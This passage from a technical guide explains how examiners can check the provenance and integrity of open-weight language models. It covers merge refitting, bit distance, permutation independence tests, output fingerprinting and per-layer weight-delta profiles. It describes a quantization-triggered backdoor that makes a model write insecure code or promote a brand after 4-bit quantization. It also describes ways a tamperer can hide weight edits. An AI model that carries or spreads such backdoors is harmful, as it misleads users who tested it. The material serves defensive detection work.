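Reproduction can succeed even when the model is malicious. Egashira and colleagues showed that an attacker can prepare a model that looks benign in full precision but misbehaves once someone else quantizes it in the ordinary way. They tested three models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, in nine GGUF formats.

One prepared version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote code without detected security flaws in 99.9% of cases at full precision, compared with 71.5% for the original model. A user who tested only the full-precision version could therefore have preferred it to the original. After quantization to Q4_K_M, the prepared version's figure fell to 20%. Another version mentioned McDonald's in 0.6% of its answers before quantization and 86.9% afterwards. Scores on general benchmarks changed little at this precision.

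The person who quantizes such a model need not know anything is wrong. An examiner who repeats the quantization from the same full-precision file gets the same result, and the half-step test also passes. Liu and Tsai say that reproduction cannot detect this attack. The attack did not work in their preliminary run of the published code on a model with half a billion parameters, so it may not succeed on every model.

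Behavioural tests therefore have to use the file people will run, in the same format. A good result for the full-precision model, or for an 8-bit version, doesn't carry over to a 4-bit one. Ordinary quantization also alters a model's outputs a little, so the examiner should expect some difference from the base even when nobody has tampered with the model.

The examiner's choice of full-precision starting file also matters. If the quantized file matches a rebuild from the original developer's weights, no third party altered the weights before they were quantized. If it matches only a rebuild from somebody's fine-tune, the examiner still has to check the fine-tune.

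Egashira and colleagues found that adding a small amount of random noise to the weights before quantization is a partial defence. The right amount varied between models, and too much made the model worse. A publisher who does this should also publish the noise or the random seed that generated it, because nobody else can reproduce the file without one of them.

### Fitting the weights of a merge

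People commonly merge models with MergeKit, an open-source toolkit introduced in *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024). It reads a short configuration file that names the parent models and the merge method. If the uploader has published this file, the examiner can repeat the merge with the same toolkit version and parent revisions, then compare the hashes of the resulting weights with those of the download.

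When that fails, or when the uploader has named only the parents, the examiner can work backwards from the weights. The simplest merges are weighted sums. For parents that share a base, each matrix of the merged model is

W_merged = W_base + λ₁ΔW₁ + λ₂ΔW₂ + …

where ΔW₁ is the first parent's matrix minus the base's, and λ₁ is the first parent's weight in the merge. All of a parent's deltas taken together are its task vector. *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026), a report on Thai and financial models, uses this form and divides the weights by their total so that they add up to 1. The formula then gives the plain weighted average of the parents, and the base cancels out.

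To find the weights, the examiner looks for the λ values that reproduce the suspect's ΔW with the smallest sum of squared errors. With two parents, this means solving two equations:

```
λ1 (ΔW1·ΔW1) + λ2 (ΔW1·ΔW2) = ΔW1·ΔW
λ1 (ΔW1·ΔW2) + λ2 (ΔW2·ΔW2) = ΔW2·ΔW
```

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Whatever the fitted sum fails to explain is the residual.

Suppose a page declares weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the examiner finds these deltas in one matrix, in thousandths:

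```
ΔW1 =  2  0     ΔW2 =  0  2     declared sum =  1.2  0.8     ΔW =  1.2  0.8
       0  1            1  0                     0.4  0.6           0.4  1.1
```

The suspect's bottom-right entry is 0.5 too high. ΔW₁·ΔW₂ is 0, so each merge weight can be computed separately, and ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ each have a dot product of 5 with themselves. The first weight is (2 × 1.2 + 1 × 1.1) / 5 = 0.7, and the second is (2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.4) / 5 = 0.4. The fitted sum leaves a residual of −0.2 in the top-left entry and 0.4 in the bottom-right.

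The fit raised the first weight from 0.6 to 0.7, which hid part of the edit, and spread the rest over two entries. If the examiner subtracts the declared sum instead, the residual is exactly the edit, 0.5 in one entry and 0 elsewhere. So when the uploader declares the weights, the examiner should use them first. In a matrix with millions of entries, an edit usually shifts the fitted weights very little, but one in the same direction as a parent's delta looks just like a larger share of that parent.

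Fitting each tensor separately helps to catch this. If every other matrix gives 0.60 and 0.40 and one gives 0.70 and 0.40, the exception needs explaining. It may be legitimate, because merges don't have to use the same mixing weights everywhere. *Assembly of Experts* (2025), which describes merges of DeepSeek models, notes that each tensor can have its own mixing weights, and its method merges only selected tensors, for example those that differ enough between the parents.

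Bin Adil and Aamir tested a fit of this kind on merges with published configurations. In one merge, the mixing weights varied from layer to layer along a curve. A single fit over all layers gave mixing weights of 0.644 and 0.356 and removed 78% of the residual left by the best single parent. The rest presumably remained partly because a single pair of mixing weights can't describe a curve. Their tool uses a sample of the model's weights, which is enough to recover a recipe, but an examiner looking for a small edit has to use every weight.

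The residual of an honest weighted merge stored in bfloat16 should consist of rounding errors of at most half a step per weight. If one matrix has a much larger residual, the examiner can measure that residual's size and stable rank as for any other ΔW.

SLERP (spherical linear interpolation), a common merge method, blends two models along an arc instead of a straight line. Each merged tensor is still a weighted sum of the two parents' matrices, but the coefficients depend on the angle between the matrices and need not add up to 1. The examiner should therefore fit the parents' full matrices instead of their deltas, one tensor at a time.

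### Merges that leave a residual

Other methods treat each weight differently, so no single λ per parent can reproduce the result. *Extend Model Merging from Fine-Tuned to Pre-Trained Large Language Models* (2024) briefly describes the two best known, TIES and DARE. TIES discards each parent's smaller deltas, then combines only the remaining deltas that agree in sign. DARE (Drop And REscale) discards deltas at random and scales up the rest to compensate.

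TIES is deterministic, so an examiner with the parents and all the settings can repeat it exactly. Without the settings, a least-squares fit leaves a large residual. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) kept only the largest 10% of deltas, so a given parent contributed nothing at most positions, whereas the fit applies the same λ to that parent's deltas at every position.

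To reproduce a DARE merge, the examiner also needs to know which deltas were randomly kept. *Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day* (2025) prints the configuration of a 70-billion-parameter merge in which DARE keeps 30% of the deltas from one parent, a DeepSeek model, and multiplies them by 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The printed settings include no random seed, so a second run would keep a different 30%.

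The residual this causes is large enough that it would hide a small edit. If a share p of the deltas survives, the typical residual is √((1 − p)/p) times the size of the parent's whole contribution, or about 1.5 times for p = 0.3.

The examiner can still partly check the merge without the seed. In that configuration, the other parent keeps all its deltas and has a weight of 0.6, while the DeepSeek model has a weight of 0.2. The toolkit normalizes these to 0.75 and 0.25. Each merged weight should therefore equal the base weight plus 0.75 times the other parent's delta, plus either nothing or about 0.83 times the DeepSeek delta. A weight that matches neither value, apart from rounding, has another origin. This check can't show that the choice of deltas was random. It also becomes weaker with more parents, because each one doubles the number of permitted values until nearly any value fits. The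 examiner also needs the other parent, which the configuration identifies only as "SFT-v1".

Bin Adil and Aamir ran into the same limit with Monarch-7B, a three-model merge that combines DARE and TIES. Their fit recovered the published weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, but their tool did not certify the model as a merge because of the residual. They noticed that residuals from DARE tend to follow the parents' deltas entry by entry, while residuals from further training do not, and they suggest using this difference in a later version to tell the two apart.

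An undisclosed parent causes a more serious problem. Its fine-tuning deltas stay in the residual, multiplied by its weight in the merge. From the residual alone, the examiner can't tell whether the uploader left out a parent, trained the model further after merging or added something harmful. The fitted weights also become misleading. When Bin Adil and Aamir replaced a true parent on the list with its ancestors, the fit gave one grandparent a weight of 0.44, although the recipe did not include it.

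The examiner can ask the uploader for the missing model's name or try likely candidates. If adding a candidate to the merge brings the residual down to rounding error in every tensor, that model was almost certainly a parent. The examiner then has to check it like the other parents, because a merge can inherit a backdoor from any of them even if the uploader followed the declared recipe exactly.

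## Testing whether the weights descend from the stated base

The examiner of a claimed fine-tune usually has no training recipe to rerun and instead has to study the weight delta, which is the checkpoint's weights minus those of the claimed base. This only works if the claimed base is the actual one. If the checkpoint descends from another model, the delta mixes the uploader's changes with every difference between two separately trained models.

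If two matrices come from separate training runs and their entries have the same spread around zero, the squared norm of their difference is about the sum of their squared norms. The relative delta norm is then about √2, or 1.41, which is far above the value for ordinary fine-tunes. An examiner who trusted a wrong base-model label would see about 1.41 in every layer and conclude that somebody had rewritten the whole model. The examiner would also miss a small edit to one matrix among all the other differences.

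Wang and colleagues subtracted the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B from those of three of its fine-tunes and plotted the differences, which formed narrow bell curves around zero. The curves were much wider when they subtracted Llama's weights from those of three models in the Mistral 7B family. The two families have almost the same architecture apart from the embedding and the output matrix, so most tensors can be subtracted without an error, and matching tensor shapes are therefore weak evidence of descent.

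### Bit distance

Wang and colleagues propose a simple measure of relatedness called bit distance, the average number of bits that differ per weight:

D(w, w′) = (1/n) × Σ H(wᵢ, w′ᵢ)

Here n is the number of weights, and H counts the positions at which two stored numbers have different bits. In bfloat16, D lies between 0 and 16. Here is one base weight next to a slightly changed version and a weight from an unrelated model:

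```
                        sign   exponent   fraction   bits that differ
base         0.02002     0     01111001   0100100
fine-tune    0.02039     0     01111001   0100111    2
unrelated   -0.01129     1     01111000   0111001    6
```

The measure is erratic for single weights. For example, 0.015564 and 0.015625 are neighbours in bfloat16, yet eight of their bits differ because the second is a power of two, where the exponent goes up by one and the fraction resets to zero. These jumps average out over billions of weights.

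The positions of the differing bits also help show whether two models are related. Within a family, Wang and colleagues found most differences in the lowest fraction bits, and the sign almost never flipped. Between families, the differences were spread nearly evenly over all positions except one or two exponent bits. Unrelated weights should have opposite signs about half the time, so an examiner can count sign flips as a quick second check.

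Wang and colleagues computed the distance for all pairs among 311 models from the Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. When they linked every pair below a fixed distance, the models formed dense groups that matched the families, with few links between groups. Pairs from different families typically scored above 6, but pairs between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which they count as separate families, scored about 4. They set the cut-off at 4 to keep these two apart, and it classified 93.5% of pairs correctly.

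The reported range for pairs within a family is less reliable. It is 3.5 to 6 in the main text but 1.5 to 6 in the appendix, and it comes from a simulation that draws both the weights and the changes to them from normal distributions. The simulation includes changes with a standard deviation of up to 0.02, about as large as the weights themselves. A light fine-tune that leaves many bfloat16 weights untouched should score much lower, and an exact copy scores 0. If the claimed base scores 1 and all other candidates score above 6, the examiner has a clear answer. The examiner needs another test if a score falls between 4 and 6.

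Bit distance can also help when the uploader names no base. Wang and colleagues discard candidates whose tensor shapes differ from the model's, then choose the remaining candidate with the smallest distance, which usually takes fewer than five comparisons. Both models must use the same number type, and the examiner should pair tensors by name.

### Symmetries and alignment

Bit distance and subtraction both compare weights position by position, but a network can compute the same function with its weights in other positions. Take an MLP with two hidden units. The matrix U produces one number per unit, an activation function replaces negative numbers with zero, and the matrix D combines the results:

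```
original     U =  1   2      D =  2   1
                  3  -1           0   1

swapped      U =  3  -1      D =  1   2
                  1   2           1   0

rescaled     U =  2   4      D =  1   1
                  3  -1           0   1
```

For the input (1, 1), the two original units produce 3 and 2, and the output is (8, 2). The swapped version exchanges the rows of U and the columns of D. The rescaled version doubles the first unit's row in U and halves its column in D. Both also give (8, 2), and they match the original on every other input.

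Subtracting the original U from the swapped one gives a relative delta norm of 1.32, close to the value for unrelated matrices. The delta also has rank one. Swapping two rows gives a rank-one delta in a matrix of any size, so an examiner who looked only at the rank could mistake a harmless swap for a targeted edit.

Many current models use a gated MLP, which has a third matrix, G, and computes D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux), where σ is the activation function and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Reordering the units means applying the same reordering to the rows of G and U and the columns of D. Multiplying a row of U by a nonzero constant and dividing the matching column of D by the same constant leaves the MLP's output unchanged for any activation function, because U's output doesn't pass through σ.

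Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) describe another symmetry that affects every layer in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. Someone can reorder the dimensions of the residual stream if they make the matching change in every tensor that reads from it or writes to it. Almost every tensor then looks different, but the model's outputs stay the same.

To undo a reordering of hidden units, the examiner aligns the two models layer by layer:

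1. Compute the cosine similarity between each unit's row in the base's U and each unit's row in the suspect's U. This is the dot product of the two rows divided by the product of their lengths, so a positive rescaling doesn't affect it.
2. Pair the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Standard algorithms exist for this assignment problem.
3. Put the suspect's units in the base's order, in every matrix of that MLP.
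4. Estimate each unit's scaling factor by dividing the dot product of its paired rows by the squared length of the base's row. Divide the suspect's row by this factor and multiply its column in D by it.

In the example, the first row of the original U has a cosine similarity of 1 with the second row of the swapped U and 0.14 with the first, so the pairing is obvious. Zhu and colleagues use the first two steps in their tests. If the uploader only reordered the weights, the tensor hashes match again after the third step, because reordering involves no rounding. Rescaling leaves small rounding differences unless the factor is a power of two.

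If someone has reordered the residual stream, the entries within each row have also moved, so the pairing fails. The examiner can first restore their order, for instance by pairing the columns of the two embedding matrices in the same way.

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reorder a model's units, so most models with a correctly stated base can be compared to it without alignment. However, a tamperer can deliberately shuffle the units to make the difference from the base weights unreadable.

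### Independence tests with exact p-values

A distance between two models' weights is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart unrelated models would be. Zhu and colleagues use the symmetry of hidden units to provide that baseline. Their null hypothesis is that the two sets of weights are independent, as they are if each model began from its own random initial weights. The models still count as independent if they were trained on the same data or if one learned from the other's outputs.

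Before training, the order of the hidden units is arbitrary, and the usual training methods treat all units alike. A copy of the base with shuffled units is therefore just as likely a result of training as the base itself. The examiner makes T shuffled copies and measures how close each one is to the suspect. For an unrelated suspect, the real base should rank at a random place among its copies. For a fine-tune it should come first, because only the real base has its units in the suspect's order. Apart from ties, the p-value is

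p = (1 + number of copies at least as close as the real base) / (T + 1)

With 99 shuffled copies, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. The p-values are exact, so unrelated models score 0.01 in exactly 1% of cases, whatever their training data. This guarantee assumes that training treated hidden units the same regardless of their position, and it would fail if a trainer had, for example, given them different learning rates by position. Only one of the two models has to meet this assumption, so an examiner who shuffles a trusted base need not trust the uploader.

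A high p-value is less informative. If the uploader shuffled the units after fine-tuning, the real base is no closer to the uploaded weights than its shuffled copies are, so the test misses the relation.

Making thousands of copies is slow, so Zhu and colleagues also developed a faster version. They pair the units of the two models by cosine similarity and compute how strongly the pairing correlates with the original order. In unrelated models the pairing is a random shuffle and the correlation has a known distribution, so they can calculate a p-value directly. They then combine the p-values of all layers into one.

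The tests covered 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had combined p-values at or below about 10⁻³⁰⁸, the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic, while the values for unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table shows some of the comparisons with Llama 2 7B. Its third column gives the logarithm of a measure of the difference between the two models' next-token probabilities, where values closer to zero mean a larger difference.

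| Model | Descends from Llama 2 7B? | Output divergence (log) | p-value from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B (first version) | No | −11.10 | 0.60 |
| Amber | No | −10.69 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Yes | −10.87 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| CodeLlama 7B | Yes | −10.62 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma 7B | Yes | −10.24 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

Llemma is a demanding case because it was trained on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as were used to train Llama 2. Its relation to Llama 2 was still detectable.

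Zhu and colleagues checked for false alarms by training two models with the same architecture, method and data but different initial weights and data order. They ran four tests on the pair at each of four points in training. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which could easily occur by chance in that many tests.

They also built a version of the test for suspect models whose units someone may have shuffled. It relies on their conjecture that anyone who reorders the rows of G must reorder those of U in the same way to preserve the output. The examiner runs the same text through both models and pairs their units twice, once using the results of G and once using those of U. The two pairings agree if the models are related, even after a shuffle, and are independent of each other if the models are unrelated.

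This version isn't proven to give exact p-values, but its scores for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread evenly, as real p-values would be. All related pairs again scored at or below about 10⁻³⁰⁸. In a harder test, Zhu and colleagues replaced each MLP of a Llama 2 fine-tune in turn with one twice as wide, trained from scratch to imitate the original. The weakest of the 32 results was still about 10⁻²⁶, in a layer where the new MLP imitated the original poorly.

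The test can also compare individual layers. Meta reported making the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, and Zhu and colleagues identified which of the larger model's 32 layers the smaller model's 28 came from. When they compared Mistral 7B with StripedHyena, which has a partly different design, the first layer's query matrix had a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁹⁰, while its G and U matrices had p-values of 0.52 and 0.72. A single result for the whole model would not have shown this difference, so the examiner should test each layer before subtracting it.

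None of these tests shows which model came first, or whether one was trained from the other or both from a third. Suppose an uploader trained from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B but listed the plain base model as the starting point. The p-value would be tiny because the models are related, but the delta from the stated base would include Meta's instruction tuning as well as the uploader's changes. The examiner should compute the delta against each official version and examine the smallest delta first.

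### Miqu-70B and misleading similarity figures

Zhu and colleagues tested Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral that has the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 70B. For comparison, they also tested two other models with that architecture, Llama 3.1 70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B. These had p-values of 0.57 and 0.54 against Llama 2 70B, whereas Miqu's was at the limit of about 10⁻³⁰⁸, so its weights share an origin with Llama 2's. Since Meta had published Llama 2 before the leak, Miqu's weights must descend from Llama 2's.

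The two unrelated models are important because a similarity figure alone can mislead. In the table above, their outputs are closer to Llama 2's than CodeLlama's are, even though CodeLlama was built from Llama 2. Further training on code changed CodeLlama's predictions a great deal, while separately trained general models often predict similar words. An examiner who used only output divergence would have wrongly judged the unrelated models more likely than CodeLlama to be related to Llama 2.

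Raw distances between weights have a similar problem. According to Zhu and colleagues, earlier researchers rejected them because related models were sometimes further apart than unrelated ones. The same distance correctly separated all the pairs once shuffled copies provided a baseline. The proof holds for any measure of closeness, so an examiner could also calibrate bit distance this way.

High similarity can also result from the choice of tensor. The short vectors that a transformer uses to rescale values often have only positive entries. If the entries of two unrelated vectors average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, their cosine similarity is about 1/(1 + 0.1²), or 0.99. For two unrelated weight matrices with entries centred on zero, it is about 0. A cosine similarity of 0.99 between rescaling vectors is therefore evidence of copying only if unrelated models score clearly lower on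 the same vectors.

### Comparing outputs when the weights can't be compared

If the suspect is only available through an online service, or its architecture has changed too much for alignment, the examiner can test lineage by comparing outputs. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send the same random text fragments to the suspect and the claimed base and count how often their next tokens match. They avoid fragments such as "To be or not to", which nearly every model continues in the same way.

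The baseline comes from control models that are not ancestors of the suspect. The claimed base passes only if it agrees with the suspect significantly more often than every control does, after a correction for the number of comparisons. For example, the suspect might agree with the claimed base on 60% of prompts and with the closest control on 50%. With 100 prompts, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 8% of the time, so the base would fail at the usual 5% level. With 1,000 prompts, the probability falls to a few in a million.

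Nikolić and colleagues tested over 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. Of the relations they reported, 5 to 10% were false (90 to 95% precision), and they missed 10 to 20% of the real ones (80 to 90% recall). They expect misses after very heavy fine-tuning, or when a control model itself descends from the claimed base. False alarms can arise when two developers independently build models for the same narrow field, such as medical diagnosis, and the controls are general models that set the baseline too low.

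The method also depends heavily on how the prompts are formatted. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) re-tested it on 770 pairs drawn from 56 checkpoints. They measured its AUC, the probability that a random related pair scores higher than a random unrelated one, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUC was 0.556 when each model received prompts in the format its developer recommends, and 0.988 when all models received plain text without a chat template. An examiner who can run both models should therefore send them identical plain text, but many online services add their own template.

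Zhang and colleagues' own method, Stemma, uses multiple-choice questions to reduce this dependence. Correct answers are weak evidence of descent, because any capable model may give them. The researchers therefore choose 40 questions that the source model answers wrongly, with confidence and regardless of the order of the options. They prefer questions on which an unrelated model rarely makes the same mistake. A suspect model that shares these mistakes is probably related to the source.

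With the recommended formats, Stemma had an AUC of 0.967. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs, it caught 87.8% of related ones, or 86 out of 98. At that rate, an examiner who searched through 100 unrelated models would get about one false match. Related pairs in this experiment also include siblings, so a match doesn't confirm the named parent. Zhang and colleagues advise against using a score as the sole basis for an accusation, and they did not test suspect models altered to evade the questions.

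Zhang and colleagues found even weaker results for another method, LLMPrint, which had an AUC of 0.516 in their benchmark. LLMPrint optimizes prompts so that the base model slightly prefers one randomly chosen word to another, then checks whether suspect models share the preference. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* that it had high detection rates and almost no false positives on about 700 variants of five base models. The two groups used different models and prompt formats, so the gap doesn't prove the original figures wrong, but it is a reason to try any such test on models of known descent before relying on it.

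Similar outputs can also come from similar training data. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave 32 models 250 fixed prompts and compared the 20 tokens that each model ranked highest near its final layer. They measured overlap as the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens across both lists. The average overlap was 0.22 between unrelated models and 0.39 between fine-tunes and their documented bases. Models from the Pythia series, which learned from the same data but share no weights, had the highest overlap, at 0.48. After a correction for words that appear whatever the prompt, the overlap was 0.33 for fine-tunes and their bases and 0.35 for the Pythia models. An examiner who took such an overlap as proof of descent could subtract the weights of an unrelated model.

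Across all 32 models, the overlap distinguished pairs in the same lineage group from other pairs with an AUC of 0.859. Wu and colleagues also tried to identify the bases of five models that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on outputs of its R1 model. The documented base was among the top two candidates every time but came first only once. In that case, the method correctly chose a mathematics version of Qwen over the general version, where a guess based on the tokenizer and model size would have been wrong. In the other four cases, a close relative came first, such as the instruction-tuned version of the same base.

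When Wu and colleagues removed the true base from the list, another model from the same developer ranked first in all five cases. Some model always ranks first, even when the true base is missing. The ranking can shorten the list of candidates, but an examiner who can get the weights should still compare them before choosing a base to subtract.

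## Measuring how much each layer changed

After identifying the right base, the examiner can subtract it from the suspect checkpoint one matrix at a time. The 32-layer model in the hashing example has 224 matrices inside its layers, plus the embedding and output matrices. The examiner makes a profile with separate figures for each matrix, because a single figure for the whole model would hide where the weights changed. If 90% of all weights are unchanged, training may have changed a tenth of the weights in every matrix, or somebody may have rewritten a tenth of the matrices and left the others alone.

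### Building the profile

For each pair of matrices, the examiner takes four steps:

1. Convert both matrices to 32-bit numbers and subtract the base from the suspect to get ΔW.
2. Compute the relative delta norm.
3. Count the unchanged weights to get the update sparsity.
4. Compute the largest singular values of ΔW, perhaps the top 50, and the stable rank.

A program can do the last step without a full SVD. It can find the top singular values by repeatedly multiplying a few random vectors by ΔW and its transpose, and the stable rank depends only on the largest singular value and the Frobenius norm.

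The examiner then plots each measure by layer number, with one line per matrix type. The examiner should compare a down-projection with those in neighbouring layers, not with a query matrix, which has a different shape and function. Shape particularly affects the stable rank. If the entries of an m by n delta were independent random numbers of similar size, its stable rank would be about mn/(√m + √n)², which is 1,024 for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and about 1,740 for a 4,096 by 14,336 matrix.

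Here are three rows from an invented profile, all for down-projections of 4,096 by 14,336:

| Layer | Relative delta norm | Unchanged weights | Two largest singular values of ΔW | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.30% | 80% | 0.032 and 0.030 | 207 |
| 5 | 0.66% | 42% | 0.900 and 0.032 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 0.29% | 80% | 0.031 and 0.030 | 211 |

In layer 5, somebody has added a rank-one change on top of ordinary training. The relative delta norm only doubles, which could be mistaken for normal variation between layers, but the stable rank falls by a factor of more than 100.

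### Which weights count as unchanged

Published figures for update sparsity differ partly because researchers use different tests for whether a weight has changed. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) treat two bfloat16 weights as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025; not the Zhu behind the independence tests) object that the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values grows with the size of the weight, so a fixed tolerance is strict for some weights and loose for others. A weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002, for example, counts as unchanged under the fixed tolerance.

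The problem affects weights below about 0.002 in magnitude, where one step is smaller than 0.00001. In a matrix whose weights follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 8% of the weights are that small. The share is larger in a matrix with smaller weights.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues instead count a weight as unchanged if the difference is at most 0.1% of the larger value. Neighbouring bfloat16 values always differ by more than 0.39%, so an examiner with two bfloat16 files can get the same result by comparing the bits and treating the two codes for zero as equal.

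If the files use different number types, the examiner should first convert the base as described for declared conversions. When the suspect is in 32 bits and the base is in bfloat16, it helps to count the changed weights both before and after rounding the suspect to bfloat16. Only the count after rounding is comparable with published figures.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

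In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies example answers and adjusts the weights so that the model reproduces them. In reinforcement learning, the model usually writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Mukherjee and colleagues also count methods such as DPO as reinforcement learning, though in these the model learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer. They compared public checkpoints from before and after each stage of training.

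Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15% of the weights unchanged in the three models checked. Reinforcement learning left 68.5 to 96% unchanged. The table shows some of the results at the usual tolerance and at a much smaller one, which is close to a bit-for-bit comparison.

| Model after training | Method | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | 86.0% | not reported |
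| DeepSeek Math 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | 77.0% | 75.3% |

Tightening the tolerance hardly affects the result for DeepSeek Math, but it raises the share of Eurus 7B's weights that count as changed from 4% to 28%. The appendix also lists an ORPO model with only 53.2% of its weights unchanged at the looser tolerance, well below the headline range. The main table's figure of 86.5% for a Llama 3 model trained with SimPO probably belongs to a related model, since the appendix gives 76.4%.

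Sparse updates don't require a short training run or an earlier supervised stage. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's updates were sparse even though its developer trained it by reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model, for more than 8,000 steps.

When Zhu, Zhang and colleagues counted by bits on newer models, they found 0.6%, 2.8% and 18.8% of weights unchanged after supervised fine-tuning, and 36 to 92% unchanged in 12 models after reinforcement learning. Within the reinforcement learning range, the lowest figures came from two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a very long training run, and the highest came from a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. Two of the models started from the same Qwen3 14B base and reached similar accuracy in mathematics, but supervised training left 18.8% of the base's weights unchanged, while reinforcement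 learning left 68.3% unchanged.

Mukherjee and colleagues examined individual layers in two models, one trained with DPO and one with PRIME. The unchanged weights were spread about evenly over the layers and matrix types, except that the short rescaling vectors hardly changed. Within a matrix, however, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that the changed weights form bands, along rows in the query, key and value matrices and along columns in the attention output matrix. The bands were in the same places in five training runs that started from the same base but used different data and methods. Bands in a map of changed weights are therefore not evidence that somebody chose particular rows to change.

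The updates also had nearly full rank, averaging 99.2 to 99.8% of the maximum in four models. This rules out an exact low-rank update but shows little else, because a random scatter of changed entries almost always has full rank, even when the entries are few, and rounding gives even a rank-one edit nearly full rank. The paper doesn't report stable ranks, so an examiner has to measure their normal values on known fine-tunes of the same base.

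### Why reinforcement learning leaves so many weights unchanged

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity to training on text that the model is already likely to produce, which calls for little change. They tested this by separating the training method from the data. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers, filtered for quality, left 91.2% of weights unchanged in one model and 69.4% in another. DPO on answers from elsewhere left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point lowered the unchanged share only from 69.8% to 68.8%.

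They also tracked the weights across the saved checkpoints of one PRIME run. About 72% never changed, 8% changed and then returned to their original values, and 20% ended up different. They took this to mean that training applied no updates to most of the weights.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues dispute that last step. They argue that many of these weights did receive updates, but that bfloat16 was too coarse to record them. A change has to exceed half a step to survive rounding:

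| Weight near | Step in bfloat16 | A change must exceed | Effect of adding 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.000015 | 0.0000076 | Moves three steps |
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | 0.00006 | None |
| 1 | 0.0078 | 0.0039 | None |

This happens easily because the learning rate is so small. AdamW, the usual training algorithm, moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate in each step. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues used a rate of 0.000001. If 300 steps all pushed a weight near 0.02 in the same direction, it would move by about 0.0003, which is enough to survive rounding. If the direction varied at random, it would typically move by about √300 × 0.000001, or 0.000017, and the saved file would have the old value. The bottom row of the table probably explains the rescaling vectors, whose entries are usually much larger than those of the matrices.

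When the researchers raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that the sparsity mostly disappears when the weights are stored in 32 bits. They think rounding is only part of the explanation, since their training software keeps its gradient sums and optimizer state in 32 bits. In their view, rounding exposes an existing tendency of reinforcement learning to change some parts of a model much less than others.

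Their evidence for this tendency is that separate training runs change many of the same weights. For pairs of runs, they measured the overlap in one layer by dividing the number of weights changed in both runs by the number changed in either. The result was 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. They then rotated some of a model's attention matrices without changing its outputs, and trained it again. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in the rotated layers but stayed high in the others. The pattern of changes therefore depends on how the base model's weights are arranged.

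The two explanations are largely compatible. Training near the model's own distribution keeps the total change small, and bfloat16 rounds small changes away. Update sparsity therefore depends on the learning rate and the number format as well as the kind of training, so supervised fine-tuning with a very low learning rate could also leave most weights unchanged.

Small weights are stored in finer steps than large ones, so small updates should change them more often. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that changes were concentrated in small weights. An examiner can check for this pattern by sorting the weights by size and plotting the share that changed. If the share is about the same at every size, rounding of small updates is a poor explanation for why so few weights changed. Nobody seems to have tested this as a way to detect tampering, so an odd curve is only a reason to look further.

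### Merged LoRA fine-tunes

A merged LoRA produces a different pattern of changes because the trainer chooses which matrices to adapt. If the trainer chose the query and value matrices, those two change in every layer, and all other matrices should match the base bit for bit.

In the adapted matrices, the singular values of ΔW drop sharply after the first r, where r is the adapter's rank. Suppose a rank-16 adapter typically changes each weight in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix by 0.0002, about 1% of a typical weight. The Frobenius norm of the change is then about 0.8, and if its 16 components are equally strong, each has a singular value of about 0.2. Saving the merged matrix in bfloat16 adds rounding errors, whose largest singular value is only about 0.004. The examiner would see 16 values near 0.2, followed by thousands at or below 0.004. With a much weaker adapter, rounding would erase many of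 the changes and make the drop less clear.

A reader can compare the number of strong singular values with the rank listed on the model page, but the two can differ for some variants. PiSSA, which Zhu, Zhang and colleagues tested, starts from the strongest part of the base matrix instead of from zero. At rank 16, the change is then the difference between two rank-16 matrices, so its rank can be as high as 32.

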